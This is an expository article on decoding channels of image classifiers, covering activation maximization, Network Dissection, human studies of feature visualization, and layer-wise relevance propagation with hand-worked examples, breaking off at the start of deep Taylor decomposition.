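# Decoding the Channels of Vision Models with Relevance Propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition

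## Channels, and how they were read from activations, 2009 to 2017

Convolutional neural networks classify images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which computes local patterns from the output of the layer before. The network learns these patterns from labelled photographs and stores them as millions of numbers, with no description of what they mean. Interpretability research tries to explain such a network in human terms. One common approach is to split a layer into its channels, the separate grids of numbers it produces, and work out what each one responds to or contributes.

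Most of this work uses activation. Researchers find the images that activate a channel most strongly and look for what those images share. A second approach uses relevance, a score for how much the channel contributed to a particular output of the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, computes that score by passing the output backwards through the network. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) adapted LRP to single channels under the abbreviation CRP, which is also expanded as "Contextual Relevance Propagation". The case for relevance depends on what activation misses, so this section describes the activation methods first.

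### A small classifier, layer by layer

Take an invented classifier that sorts colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into three classes: bus, cat and bird. The input is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, one for each pixel and primary colour. The first convolutional layer has eight filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 3 × 3 × 3, so 27 weights, plus one constant called the bias. The network lays the filter over a corner of the picture, multiplies the 27 numbers underneath by the 27 weights, adds up the products and the bias, and writes down the sum $z$. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. There are 30 × 30 places where the filter fits, so one filter yields a grid of 900 sums. Each sum then goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

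$$a = \max(0, z)$$

The resulting grid is a channel. Each position in it is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation. All 900 neurons use the same 27 weights, so they respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture, which is why the whole grid has one name.

The second layer takes the eight channels as its input. Each of its filters has 3 × 3 × 8 weights, and sixteen such filters would produce sixteen channels of 28 × 28 neurons. Real networks have many more layers and channels; lecture slides from Georgia Tech's deep learning course *CS 4803 / 7643* use a layer of 128 channels with 13 × 13 neurons each. Channels at different depths respond to different things. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in one well-known network from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

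At the end, the small classifier averages each of its sixteen last channels into a single number $m_c$ and computes a score for every class $k$:

$$s_k = \sum_c v_{kc}\, m_c + b_k$$

This is the class score, or logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one. The difference matters when explaining an output, because the probability of "bus" also rises when the scores for "cat" and "bird" fall, even without new evidence of a bus.

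Researchers in this field often use "filter", "channel", "feature map" and "unit" for the same thing. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that "unit" can also mean a single neuron in a layer with no spatial grid.

### What excites a channel, and what the model uses it for

Decoding a channel means stating in human terms what it responds to or what it does for the output. A channel can respond strongly to a picture and still add little to a class score. Suppose that in the small classifier, channel 5 has an average activation of 4.0 on some picture and channel 9 has an average of 1.0. If the weight to "bus" is 0.1 from channel 5 and 2.0 from channel 9, then channel 5 adds 0.4 to the bus score and channel 9 adds 2.0. If channel 5 also has a weight of −1.5 to "cat", it lowers the cat score by 6.0. Someone who looked only at activations would wrongly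 rank channel 5 above channel 9 for "bus" and would miss channel 5's effect on the cat score.

In this last layer, the weights give each channel's contribution directly. In earlier layers, a channel affects the output through every later layer and many ReLUs, so tracing its contribution requires a separate method. Achtibat and colleagues report that how strongly an image activates a channel does not always correspond to how useful the channel is to the model on that image. The methods that follow all show what activates a channel. Their inventors did not test the assumption that this also shows how the model uses it.

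### Building an image by gradient ascent

Activation maximization, or ActMax, represents a channel or neuron by the inputs that activate it most. The name comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They treated the search as an optimization problem over all possible images. With the trained parameters $\theta$ held fixed, and $h_{ij}$ standing for the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, they looked for

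$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

The constraint fixes the norm of the image vector, since otherwise brighter pixels alone could raise the activation without limit. The procedure starts from random pixels. At each iteration, it computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, changes the image in that direction to raise the activation fastest, and rescales the image vector to the average norm of the training examples. It repeats this until the activation stops growing.

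Their networks were older designs without convolutions, trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural photographs. For a unit in the third layer, most of the nine gradient ascent runs from random starts arrived at roughly the same picture. This was surprising because such a unit is a complicated function of its input, and each run could easily have ended up somewhere different.

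Maximizing an activation without further constraints fails on modern image classifiers. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) studied GoogLeNet (also known as Inception V1), a network trained on the photo collection ImageNet, and mostly maximized whole channels instead of single neurons. Unconstrained optimization produced images full of fine-grained noise that activated the network strongly but in which a person could make out very little. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore shifted, scaled and rotated the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements could build up. They also ran the optimization in a transformed space in which neighbouring pixels and colours are no longer correlated. This produced the vivid images that many people now associate with the inside of a neural network, though the images are partly a product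 of these constraints. The paper acknowledges that with the strongest constraints, such as a separate model trained to generate realistic pictures, it becomes unclear how much of the image comes from the network under study and how much from the constraint.

Olah and colleagues optimize images to isolate what causes a channel to activate. A dataset photo that activates a channel contains much besides the pattern responsible, while an optimized image should contain only what drives the activation. But a single optimized image can show too little of what the channel responds to. One GoogLeNet channel yielded an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah and colleagues optimized for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. Dataset photos supported this, including one of a spoon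 whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Channels that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and no single image or phrase is enough to describe them.

### Ranking images from a dataset

The other form of ActMax needs no optimization. The researcher runs every image of a dataset through the network, records the channel's activations, and keeps the images at the top. A channel has many neurons, so their activations $z_i(x)$ on an image $x$ have to become one number before any ranking can start. Achtibat and colleagues set out the two usual choices, the sum and the maximum:

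$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x) \qquad\qquad T_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i z_i(x)$$

They then sort the dataset by $T$ in descending order, and the first $k$ images become the channel's reference images.

The two formulas can choose quite different pictures. In a 28 × 28 channel, an image that gives 0.1 at all 784 positions has a sum of 78.4 and a maximum of 0.1. An image that gives 5.0 at ten positions and zero elsewhere has a sum of 50 and a maximum of 5.0. The sum prefers the first and the maximum prefers the second. The sum therefore tends towards images in which the pattern recurs all over, such as textures, while the maximum finds a strong local instance that may fill only a small part of the frame and can be hard to spot. If the ranking uses values from before the ReLU, negative activations also cancel positive ones in the sum, and the usual remedy is to apply the ReLU first. (Relevance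 maximization, or RelMax, keeps the sorting and replaces $z_i$ with a relevance score.)

In *XAI beyond looking at heatmaps*, Binder (2022) examines one channel from a late layer of a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, after further training on the photo dataset Pascal VOC. The three images that activate the channel most all show buses, and he concludes that it has learnt to detect views of buses. He may well be right, but his conclusion rests on three photographs, and photographs of buses also share windows, roads and large painted panels.

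Erhan and colleagues had already noted this difficulty when they considered ranking dataset samples by activation, before they turned to gradient ascent. They objected that ranking doesn't determine how many samples to keep or how to combine them. "Ideally, we would like to find out what these samples have in common," they wrote, adding that perhaps only part of each input causes the activation, which is hard to see by inspection. A synthesized image avoids some of these problems, but a person still has to look at it and find a word for what it shows.

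### Matching channels to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) fixed the vocabulary in advance so that no person had to name the channels. They merged several annotated image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most objects and parts are outlined, so the dataset records which pixels of an image belong to, say, a lamp.

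The method treats each channel as though it were a lamp detector, then a wheel detector, and so on through the list. For channel $k$ it first finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed across the whole dataset. It enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the annotation and marks every position at or above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$. It then compares this mask with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ for concept $c$ by intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the area they cover together, summed over the images:

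$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A channel counts as a detector for a concept when this score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the channel is named after the highest-scoring one.

The threshold of 0.04 is very low partly because the mask is strict. If a concept fills 5% of all pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, even perfect placement gives an IoU of only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. A label like "lamp" from this procedure means only that lamps are the best match on the list, and the channel may also respond to other things. A channel tuned to something outside the list gets a poor score even if a person can see its pattern clearly.

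To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed online raters 15 images, highlighted the patches that activated the channel most strongly, and asked whether a given phrase described most of those patches. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained to recognize places. They compared only channels for which raters had already accepted a human-written description.

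| Layer of AlexNet | Channels with an accepted human description | Human description judged apt by a second group | Network Dissection label judged apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels do worse than the human descriptions in every layer. They do best in the last layer, where objects and parts dominate. In the first layer most of them fail, because there were no suitable words for simple colours and textures. The first column also shows that even in the fifth layer, raters accepted no description for about a quarter of the channels.

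Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are more interpretable than random mixtures of channels, since every attempt to decode single channels depends on this. Earlier work had found that they were not, which would leave no particular reason to study one channel instead of a blend of all 256. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the fifth layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. A matching change in the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network loses no ability to classify. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that single channels are significantly more interpretable than random directions. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often looked interpretable to them, though less often than channels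 did. On this evidence, channels are a reasonable place to start, but some of what a network represents will be spread across several of them.

### Tests with people and with altered networks

For years the main evidence for synthesized images was that they looked meaningful. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such images help people predict what a channel will do. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of Inception V1 and nine that activate it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activates it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In one condition the reference images were synthesized with the optimization method of Olah and his co-authors,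 and in the other they were photographs from ImageNet, which Borowski and colleagues intended as a simple baseline.

Photographs, the baseline, helped people more than synthesized images did. In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 92% with photographs and 82% with synthesized images, and people answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With no reference images, they were close to chance. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found a wider gap, 91% against 72%. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy dropped to 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthesized image, so a good part of the information comes from comparing several examples. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that researchers had picked out as especially interpretable gave no significant advantage over random ones, which is evidence against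 the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than it is.

The design of the experiment helped produce these high scores. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range, and Borowski and colleagues describe their numbers as an approximate upper bound on how helpful the images can be. The task is also easier than decoding, because participants had to match a picture to a set of pictures without saying what the set had in common. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not tell what those choices were based on. It seems quite possible to pass this test by noticing a general resemblance that one could not describe, or would describe wrongly.

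Geirhos and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Borowski's, showed that the image synthesized for a channel can be unrelated to what the channel does on photographs. They built a six-unit circuit into Inception V1 from two existing units and four new ones, which include a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesized images with 99.49% accuracy. On a photograph, the circuit passes on the output of, for example, a feather unit, but during gradient ascent it passes on the output of a doughnut unit, so visualizing the combined unit produces a doughnut. Adding such a circuit to every unit of the last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, applied to a ResNet-50, made all 512 channels of a layer yield nearly the same image with no change in accuracy.

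Few people will encounter a network rigged in this way, so an experiment on an unaltered network is more informative. Geirhos and colleagues studied the class units in the last layer of Inception V1, where it is known what each unit should detect. They compared how the network processes a synthesized "cat" image and real cat photographs by correlating the activations at each layer. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the value stayed near 0, meaning the synthesized cat was about as similar to real cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. This suggests that the synthesized image activates the cat unit largely through different processing from real cat photographs. The experiment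 covers only class units and one visualization method, and it is an open question how far the result applies to channels in the middle of a network.

They also proved a limit that better image quality cannot remove. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. Guessing the midpoint for every other input gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same two extremes that behaves differently in between. This limit describes the worst case, and trained networks may be far more predictable. But the reasoning does not depend on the images being synthetic, so the limit also seems to apply to top-ranked photographs when a person sees nothing else.

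Geirhos and colleagues cite further human studies from 2021 and 2024 as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of synthesized images. They advise using such images to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and always alongside photographs from a dataset. They warn that photographs can also mislead, since work from 2024 showed that someone with access to the model can manipulate which ones rank highest.

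## Layer-wise relevance propagation, 2015

A classifier that labels a photograph "cat" gives no indication of which parts of the photograph led to the label. In July 2015, Bach, Binder and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed to split the class score $f(x)$ into one number for every pixel $d$:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$$

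The number $R_d$ is the pixel's relevance. A positive value marks evidence for the class, and a negative value marks evidence against it.

In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_d w_d x_d + b$, pixel $d$ contributes $w_d x_d$ to the score. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, since many layers and ReLUs lie between the pixels and the score. The common tool before LRP was sensitivity analysis, which displays the size of the score's gradient with respect to each pixel. This measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. In the linear model the gradient is $w_d$ whatever the picture contains, so a pixel with value zero can look important although it adds nothing to the score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector, where sensitivity analysis explains what would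 make an image more or less a car, while a decomposition of the score explains what makes it a car.

### The backward pass

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass and stores every activation. Write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for its weight to neuron $j$ in the next layer. Neuron $i$ then contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, whose total before the ReLU is

$$z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

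The user next picks an output to explain, usually the logit of the predicted class. That output neuron's relevance is its score, and the other class neurons get zero. The user can choose any class, for example to look for evidence of "dog" in a picture that the network classifies as a cat.

From there relevance moves down one layer at a time. The basic rule gives each input of neuron $j$ a share of $R_j$ in proportion to what that input contributed on the way up:

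$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the first receives three quarters of $R_j$ and the second one quarter. A neuron usually feeds several neurons above it, so its own relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from all of them:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Applying these two formulas to every layer gives a number for each colour value of each pixel. Adding the three numbers for each pixel gives its score, and colouring the pixels by score gives the heatmap.

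Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in a small window, so the neuron that supplied it receives all the relevance. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights, so the formulas above apply to it directly. The procedure takes about as much computation as one gradient. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) reports that implementations on graphics processors produce hundreds of heatmaps per second.

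### Conservation

The relevance in every layer adds up to the same total, the score $f(x)$. The proof needs only two facts. First, a neuron hands out exactly what it has. Without a bias, $z_j$ is the sum of the $z_{ij}$, so the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to one and $\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j$. Second, a neuron's relevance is by definition the sum of the shares it receives. The lower layer's total is therefore the sum of all the shares that pass between the two layers. Each share also comes out of the relevance of one upper neuron, so the same shares add up to the upper layer's total:

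$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j$$

The same argument applies to each pair of neighbouring layers, from the output down to the pixels. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which is conserved at each junction of a circuit and therefore in the circuit as a whole.

Biases make the equality approximate, because the shares then add up to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$. If the bias contributes a third of $z_j$, a third of $R_j$ is assigned to the bias and does not reach the pixels.

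Conservation is also a weak requirement, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose a linear model has two inputs that contribute 5 and −2, for a score of 3. Dividing the 3 in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions gives 2.14 and 0.86. These sum to 3, but the second input now appears to support a result it works against. They nevertheless define LRP by the two equations for $\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j}$ and $R_i$ alone, so LRP is a family of methods, and the user chooses the rule.

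### Two channels worked by hand

A very small network shows what the choice involves. It has two inputs, two hidden channels of one neuron each, one output and no biases:

$$A = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) \qquad B = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) \qquad f = A + 6B$$

For $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the activations are $A = 3$ and $B = 1$, and the output is $3 + 6 = 9$. The basic rule divides this output according to the contributions, so A gets a relevance of 3 and B gets 6. B is therefore twice as relevant as A, even though its activation is only a third as large.

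One layer further down, the inputs contributed 2 and 1 to A, so A's relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1. They contributed 2 and −1 to B, which add up to 1, so B's relevance of 6 splits into 12 and −6.

| | Share from A | Share from B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 2$ | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | −6 | −5 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Multiplying the gradient by the inputs gives the same numbers more quickly. While both channels are active, $f = (x_1 + x_2) + 6(x_1 - x_2) = 7x_1 - 5x_2$, so the gradient is $(7, -5)$ and the products are 14 and −5.

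The basic rule equals gradient times input in any network built from linear layers and ReLUs. Suppose that $R_j = a_j\, \partial f / \partial a_j$ holds in some layer, as it does at the output, where the relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. An active ReLU has $a_j = z_j$, so $R_j / z_j = \partial f / \partial a_j$. An inactive one has no relevance to pass on. Summing over the active neurons,

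$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

and the same relation holds one layer down. Bach and colleagues stress that LRP needs no derivatives and works even for activation functions that have none. That is true, but in a ReLU network the basic rule computes nothing that the gradient doesn't already provide.

The basic rule also inherits the gradient's instability. If $x_2$ rises to 1.99, channel B drops to 0.01, the output is 4.05, and the rule assigns 14 to $x_1$ and −9.95 to $x_2$. At $x_2 = 2.01$, channel B is off, the output is 4.01, and the inputs get 2 and 2.01. The output has changed by only 0.04, but the relevance of $x_1$ has fallen from 14 to 2. A deep network has many such switching points. Samek and colleagues attribute the noisy heatmaps that the rule produces in deep networks to this problem, known as shattered gradients,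 and would reserve the rule for simple functions such as the topmost layers of an image classifier.

### Epsilon, alpha-beta, z-plus and gamma

The basic rule also has trouble within a single neuron. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares become enormous. For example, if a neuron has relevance 1 and its two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, the inputs receive relevance 100 and −99. The four modified rules below reduce these values in different ways.

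| Rule | Share of first input | Share of second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 9.09 | −9.00 | 0.09 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 1 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator, with the sign of $z_j$, so that it can't approach zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

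The constant absorbs part of the relevance, so relevance is no longer conserved. Neurons with a small total lose the largest fraction. This can help, because it suppresses neurons whose inputs are weak or contradictory. With a network trained on ImageNet and photographs from Wikimedia Commons, Bach and colleagues found that a small constant of 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, while a constant of 100 gave coarser and more positive heatmaps. They describe their explanation for this as a qualitative argument that they checked on a small number of images.

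The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by treating the positive contributions $z_{ij}^+$ and the negative contributions $z_{ij}^-$ separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_h z_{hj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_h z_{hj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Each fraction lies between zero and one, so no share can exceed $\alpha R_j$ in size. Bach and colleagues wrote the constraint as $\alpha + \beta = 1$ with a negative $\beta$, so their setting of $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ is $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in the later notation used here. The rule conserves a neuron's relevance as long as the neuron has contributions of both signs. If it has no negative ones, the second fraction is undefined, and dropping that fraction would multiply the relevance by $\alpha$.

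Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes the second fraction altogether. The result is the z-plus rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_h z_{hj}^+}\, R_j$$

In the two-channel network, A still gives 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Only $x_1$ contributed positively to B, so it receives all of B's relevance of 6. The inputs therefore receive 8 and 1, which again sum to 9. The sudden jump also disappears. At $x_2 = 1.99$ the z-plus rule gives the inputs 2.06 and 1.99, and at $x_2 = 2.01$ it gives them 2 and 2.01. Montavon and colleagues show the same smoothness on a network that computes the larger of two inputs, and on a handwritten digit that they slide across the image.

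But z-plus hides evidence against the output. At the original inputs, raising $x_2$ lowers $f$, and z-plus still reports a positive relevance for it.

The gamma rule, which Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, added in 2019, is a compromise. It strengthens the positive weights by a factor and leaves the negative ones in place:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_h a_h (w_{hj} + \gamma w_{hj}^+)}\, R_j$$

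With $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z-plus rule. For the two-channel network, $\gamma = 1$ gives 10 and −1.

The same network and input can yield 14 and −5, 10 and −1, or 8 and 1. All three pairs sum to 9, so conservation is not enough to choose between them. Early advice on which rule to use came largely from experience. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues report that alpha-beta with 2 and 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, while z-plus was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. Samek and colleagues suggest trying z-plus first on an unfamiliar ReLU network because it has no parameter to set, although they find its heatmaps somewhat unselective on typical image classifiers. Later work derived several of the rules from Taylor expansions and combined different rules at different depths.

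### Scores for the hidden channels

On its way to the pixels, the backward pass assigns a relevance to every neuron in every hidden layer. Adding up the neurons of one channel over all positions gives the channel's relevance:

$$R_c = \sum_{p} R_{c,p}$$

For the last layer of the bus, cat and bird classifier described earlier, the basic rule gives each channel its weight times its average activation. For "bus", channel 5 gets 0.4 and channel 9 gets 2.0. Earlier layers have no such product, but LRP still gives each channel a comparable number. Because relevance is conserved, each number is a share of the output. In the two-channel network, for example, B accounts for two thirds of it.

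Activations have no common unit of this kind. If B's incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10, the network still computes the same function. B's activation rises from 1 to 10 and now exceeds A's, but its relevance is still 6 under both the basic rule and z-plus. Bach and colleagues make the related point that LRP's relevance scores depend on the higher layers, unlike a plot of the activations from a forward pass.

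The hidden scores depend on the rule, as the pixel scores do. The basic rule and z-plus give A and B the same scores only because neither channel lowers the output. If we add a third channel with activation 2 and an outgoing weight of −1, the output becomes 7. The basic rule then gives the three channels 3, 6 and −2, while z-plus gives them 2.33, 4.67 and 0. The third channel therefore looks irrelevant under z-plus even though it lowers the output.

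For years the developers of LRP treated the hidden scores as a by-product. Bach and colleagues' published algorithm returns only the pixel scores. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a summary by one of the institutes behind the method, likewise describes the result as a heatmap of input features. In the 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues hint at another use when they note that one can filter the backward pass to include only the relevance flowing through a certain neuron or feature map. This would separate components that a single heatmap mixes.

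The early heatmaps show why that might be useful. In a photograph of a tabby cat, Bach and colleagues found high relevance on the fur and on the road beneath the cat. They plausibly attribute the road's relevance to its similarity to the fur in colour and texture. But the heatmap shows only the location, so a viewer has to guess which feature the network detected there.

### Removing the most relevant pixels

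The first tests of LRP evaluated only the pixel scores. They were based on the idea that if a heatmap ranks pixels correctly, destroying the top-ranked ones should make the class score fall sharply.

Bach and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, with a ReLU network that classified 99.2% of them correctly. They "flipped" pixels by reversing the sign of their values, which ran from −1 for white to 1 for black. The prediction for the true digit fell quickly when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and much more slowly when they began with pixels whose relevance was close to zero. Some of the most relevant pixels lay on the blank background, such as the empty left side of a 3, which distinguishes it from an 8. Flipping the most relevant pixels turned threes into eights. The relevance of blank pixels is a good reason not to grade heatmaps by how well they outline the object. Bach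 and colleagues concede that digits somewhat favour their method, since the task is easy to learn and people and networks may solve it in similar ways.

A larger comparison on photographs followed in September, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* by Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015). They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, a random order, and deconvolution, an earlier method that runs the filters backwards and discards negative signals. For each heatmap, they divided the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the squares by their scores. They then replaced the squares with random colours one at a time, most relevant first, and recorded the class score each time. The first 100 replacements covered 15.7% of the image. They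 repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, the average drop in score over all $L$ steps and all images:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. If two replacements take a score from 10 to 6 and then to 4, the drops are 0, 4 and 6, and the AOPC is 3.3. If the score only falls to 9 and then 8, the AOPC is 1.

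LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of alpha-beta. Deconvolution came second. Sensitivity analysis did worst, and on SUN397 it scored below the random order. Samek and colleagues present these results as curves without listing the values. They do give numbers for a secondary measure, heatmap file size, reasoning that a heatmap free of noise compresses better. On ImageNet, PNG files averaged 154 KB for LRP, 164 KB for deconvolution and 177 KB for sensitivity analysis. A small file is weak evidence of a good heatmap, though, because a heatmap with little noise can still highlight the wrong parts of an image.

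One weakness of the removal test is that the score may fall partly because a photograph covered in squares of random colour resembles nothing in the training data. Comparing the result with removal in random order offers some protection, since that damages the image just as much. Still, Montavon and colleagues warn that the outcome depends on how the pixels are removed, and they advise keeping the altered images as close to real ones as possible.

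Samek and colleagues also left gradient times input out of their comparison, though they included the size of the gradient. One of their LRP variants used the epsilon rule with a constant of only 0.01, which in a ReLU network should come close to the basic rule and hence to gradient times input. Part of LRP's lead may therefore come from multiplying by the input, which doesn't require LRP. Montavon and colleagues later included gradient times input in a small demonstration on a handwritten digit, in which they blackened squares of 4 × 4 pixels. The score dropped faster with the version of LRP built on the z-plus rule than with either gradient times input or sensitivity analysis.

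## Deep Taylor decomposition, 2015 to 2017

The first LRP rules were justified mainly by conservation and experience with heatmaps. Later in 2015, five of LRP's six inventors looked for a derivation in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015), which treated each step of the backward pass as a small Taylor expansion. Each rule is then based on comparing a neuron's actual inputs with other inputs for which the neuron's relevance would be zero.

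### Expanding a function around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and its slopes at a reference point. For a class score $f$, an image $x$ and a reference image $\tilde{x}$, it reads

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

If the reference image is a root point, meaning that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the first term disappears. What remains is one number per pixel plus the higher-order terms, which mostly involve several pixels at once and are hard to divide among them. Montavon and colleagues drop those terms and take the numbers as the pixels' relevance:

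$$R_p = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

They illustrate this with an imagined building detector. The root point is the same photograph with the building blurred, so the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ contains only the building, and the trees and sky around it get no relevance. A good root point removes the object and changes as little else as possible, which suggests taking the root point nearest to $x$. At that point, the gradient of a smooth function has the same direction as the difference, so no pixel gets negative relevance. But the higher-order terms are usually not zero, so the pixels' relevance values don't add up to the score.

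Sensitivity analysis also fits this scheme. Expanding around a point an infinitesimal step from $x$ in the direction of steepest descent gives relevances proportional to the squared slopes. The score hardly changes over such a short distance, so nearly all of it stays in $f(\tilde{x})$ and is not assigned to any pixel.

### Why one expansion of the whole network fails

Samek and colleagues use the function $f(x, y) = xy$ to show where the approach fails. At $x = 2$ and $y = 3$ the value is 6. The origin is a root, but both slopes are zero there, so neither input gets any relevance. The root (0, 3) gives all 6 to $x$, and the root (2, 0) gives all 6 to $y$. The two inputs matter only jointly, which a sum of separate terms can't express.

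In a deep network, finding the nearest root takes an iterative search, which is slow if the network is large and may fail. An image has so many pixels that the search can reach many roots, only a few of which resemble real photographs. Networks often behave erratically on images even slightly outside the range of natural ones, so a poorly chosen root gives a noisy heatmap.

A ReLU network without biases has one root that can be found without a search, by shrinking the image towards zero. The score shrinks in proportion, so the expansion has no higher-order terms and reduces to gradient times input. This gives the same result as the basic LRP rule, including its noise. Samek and colleagues also attribute spurious negative relevance to the distance between a photograph and an all-zero image.

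The two-channel network from the previous section shows how splitting up the problem can help. Its output was $f = A + 6B$, with $A = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $B = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. If the inputs can't be negative, $f$ is zero only at the origin, because $A$ is zero nowhere else. For the input (2, 1), expanding $f$ in one step therefore assigns 14 to $x_1$ and −5 to $x_2$. Channel $B$ on its own is zero wherever $x_1 = x_2$, including at several points close to the input.

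### One expansion for each neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition, or DTD, expands the relevance of one neuron at a time over the layer below. It starts with the relevance of the output neuron, written as a function of the activations one layer down, and expands that function around a root. This gives the relevance of each neuron in that layer. The procedure then expands each of those relevances over the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. For neurons $j$ and the neurons $i$ below them,

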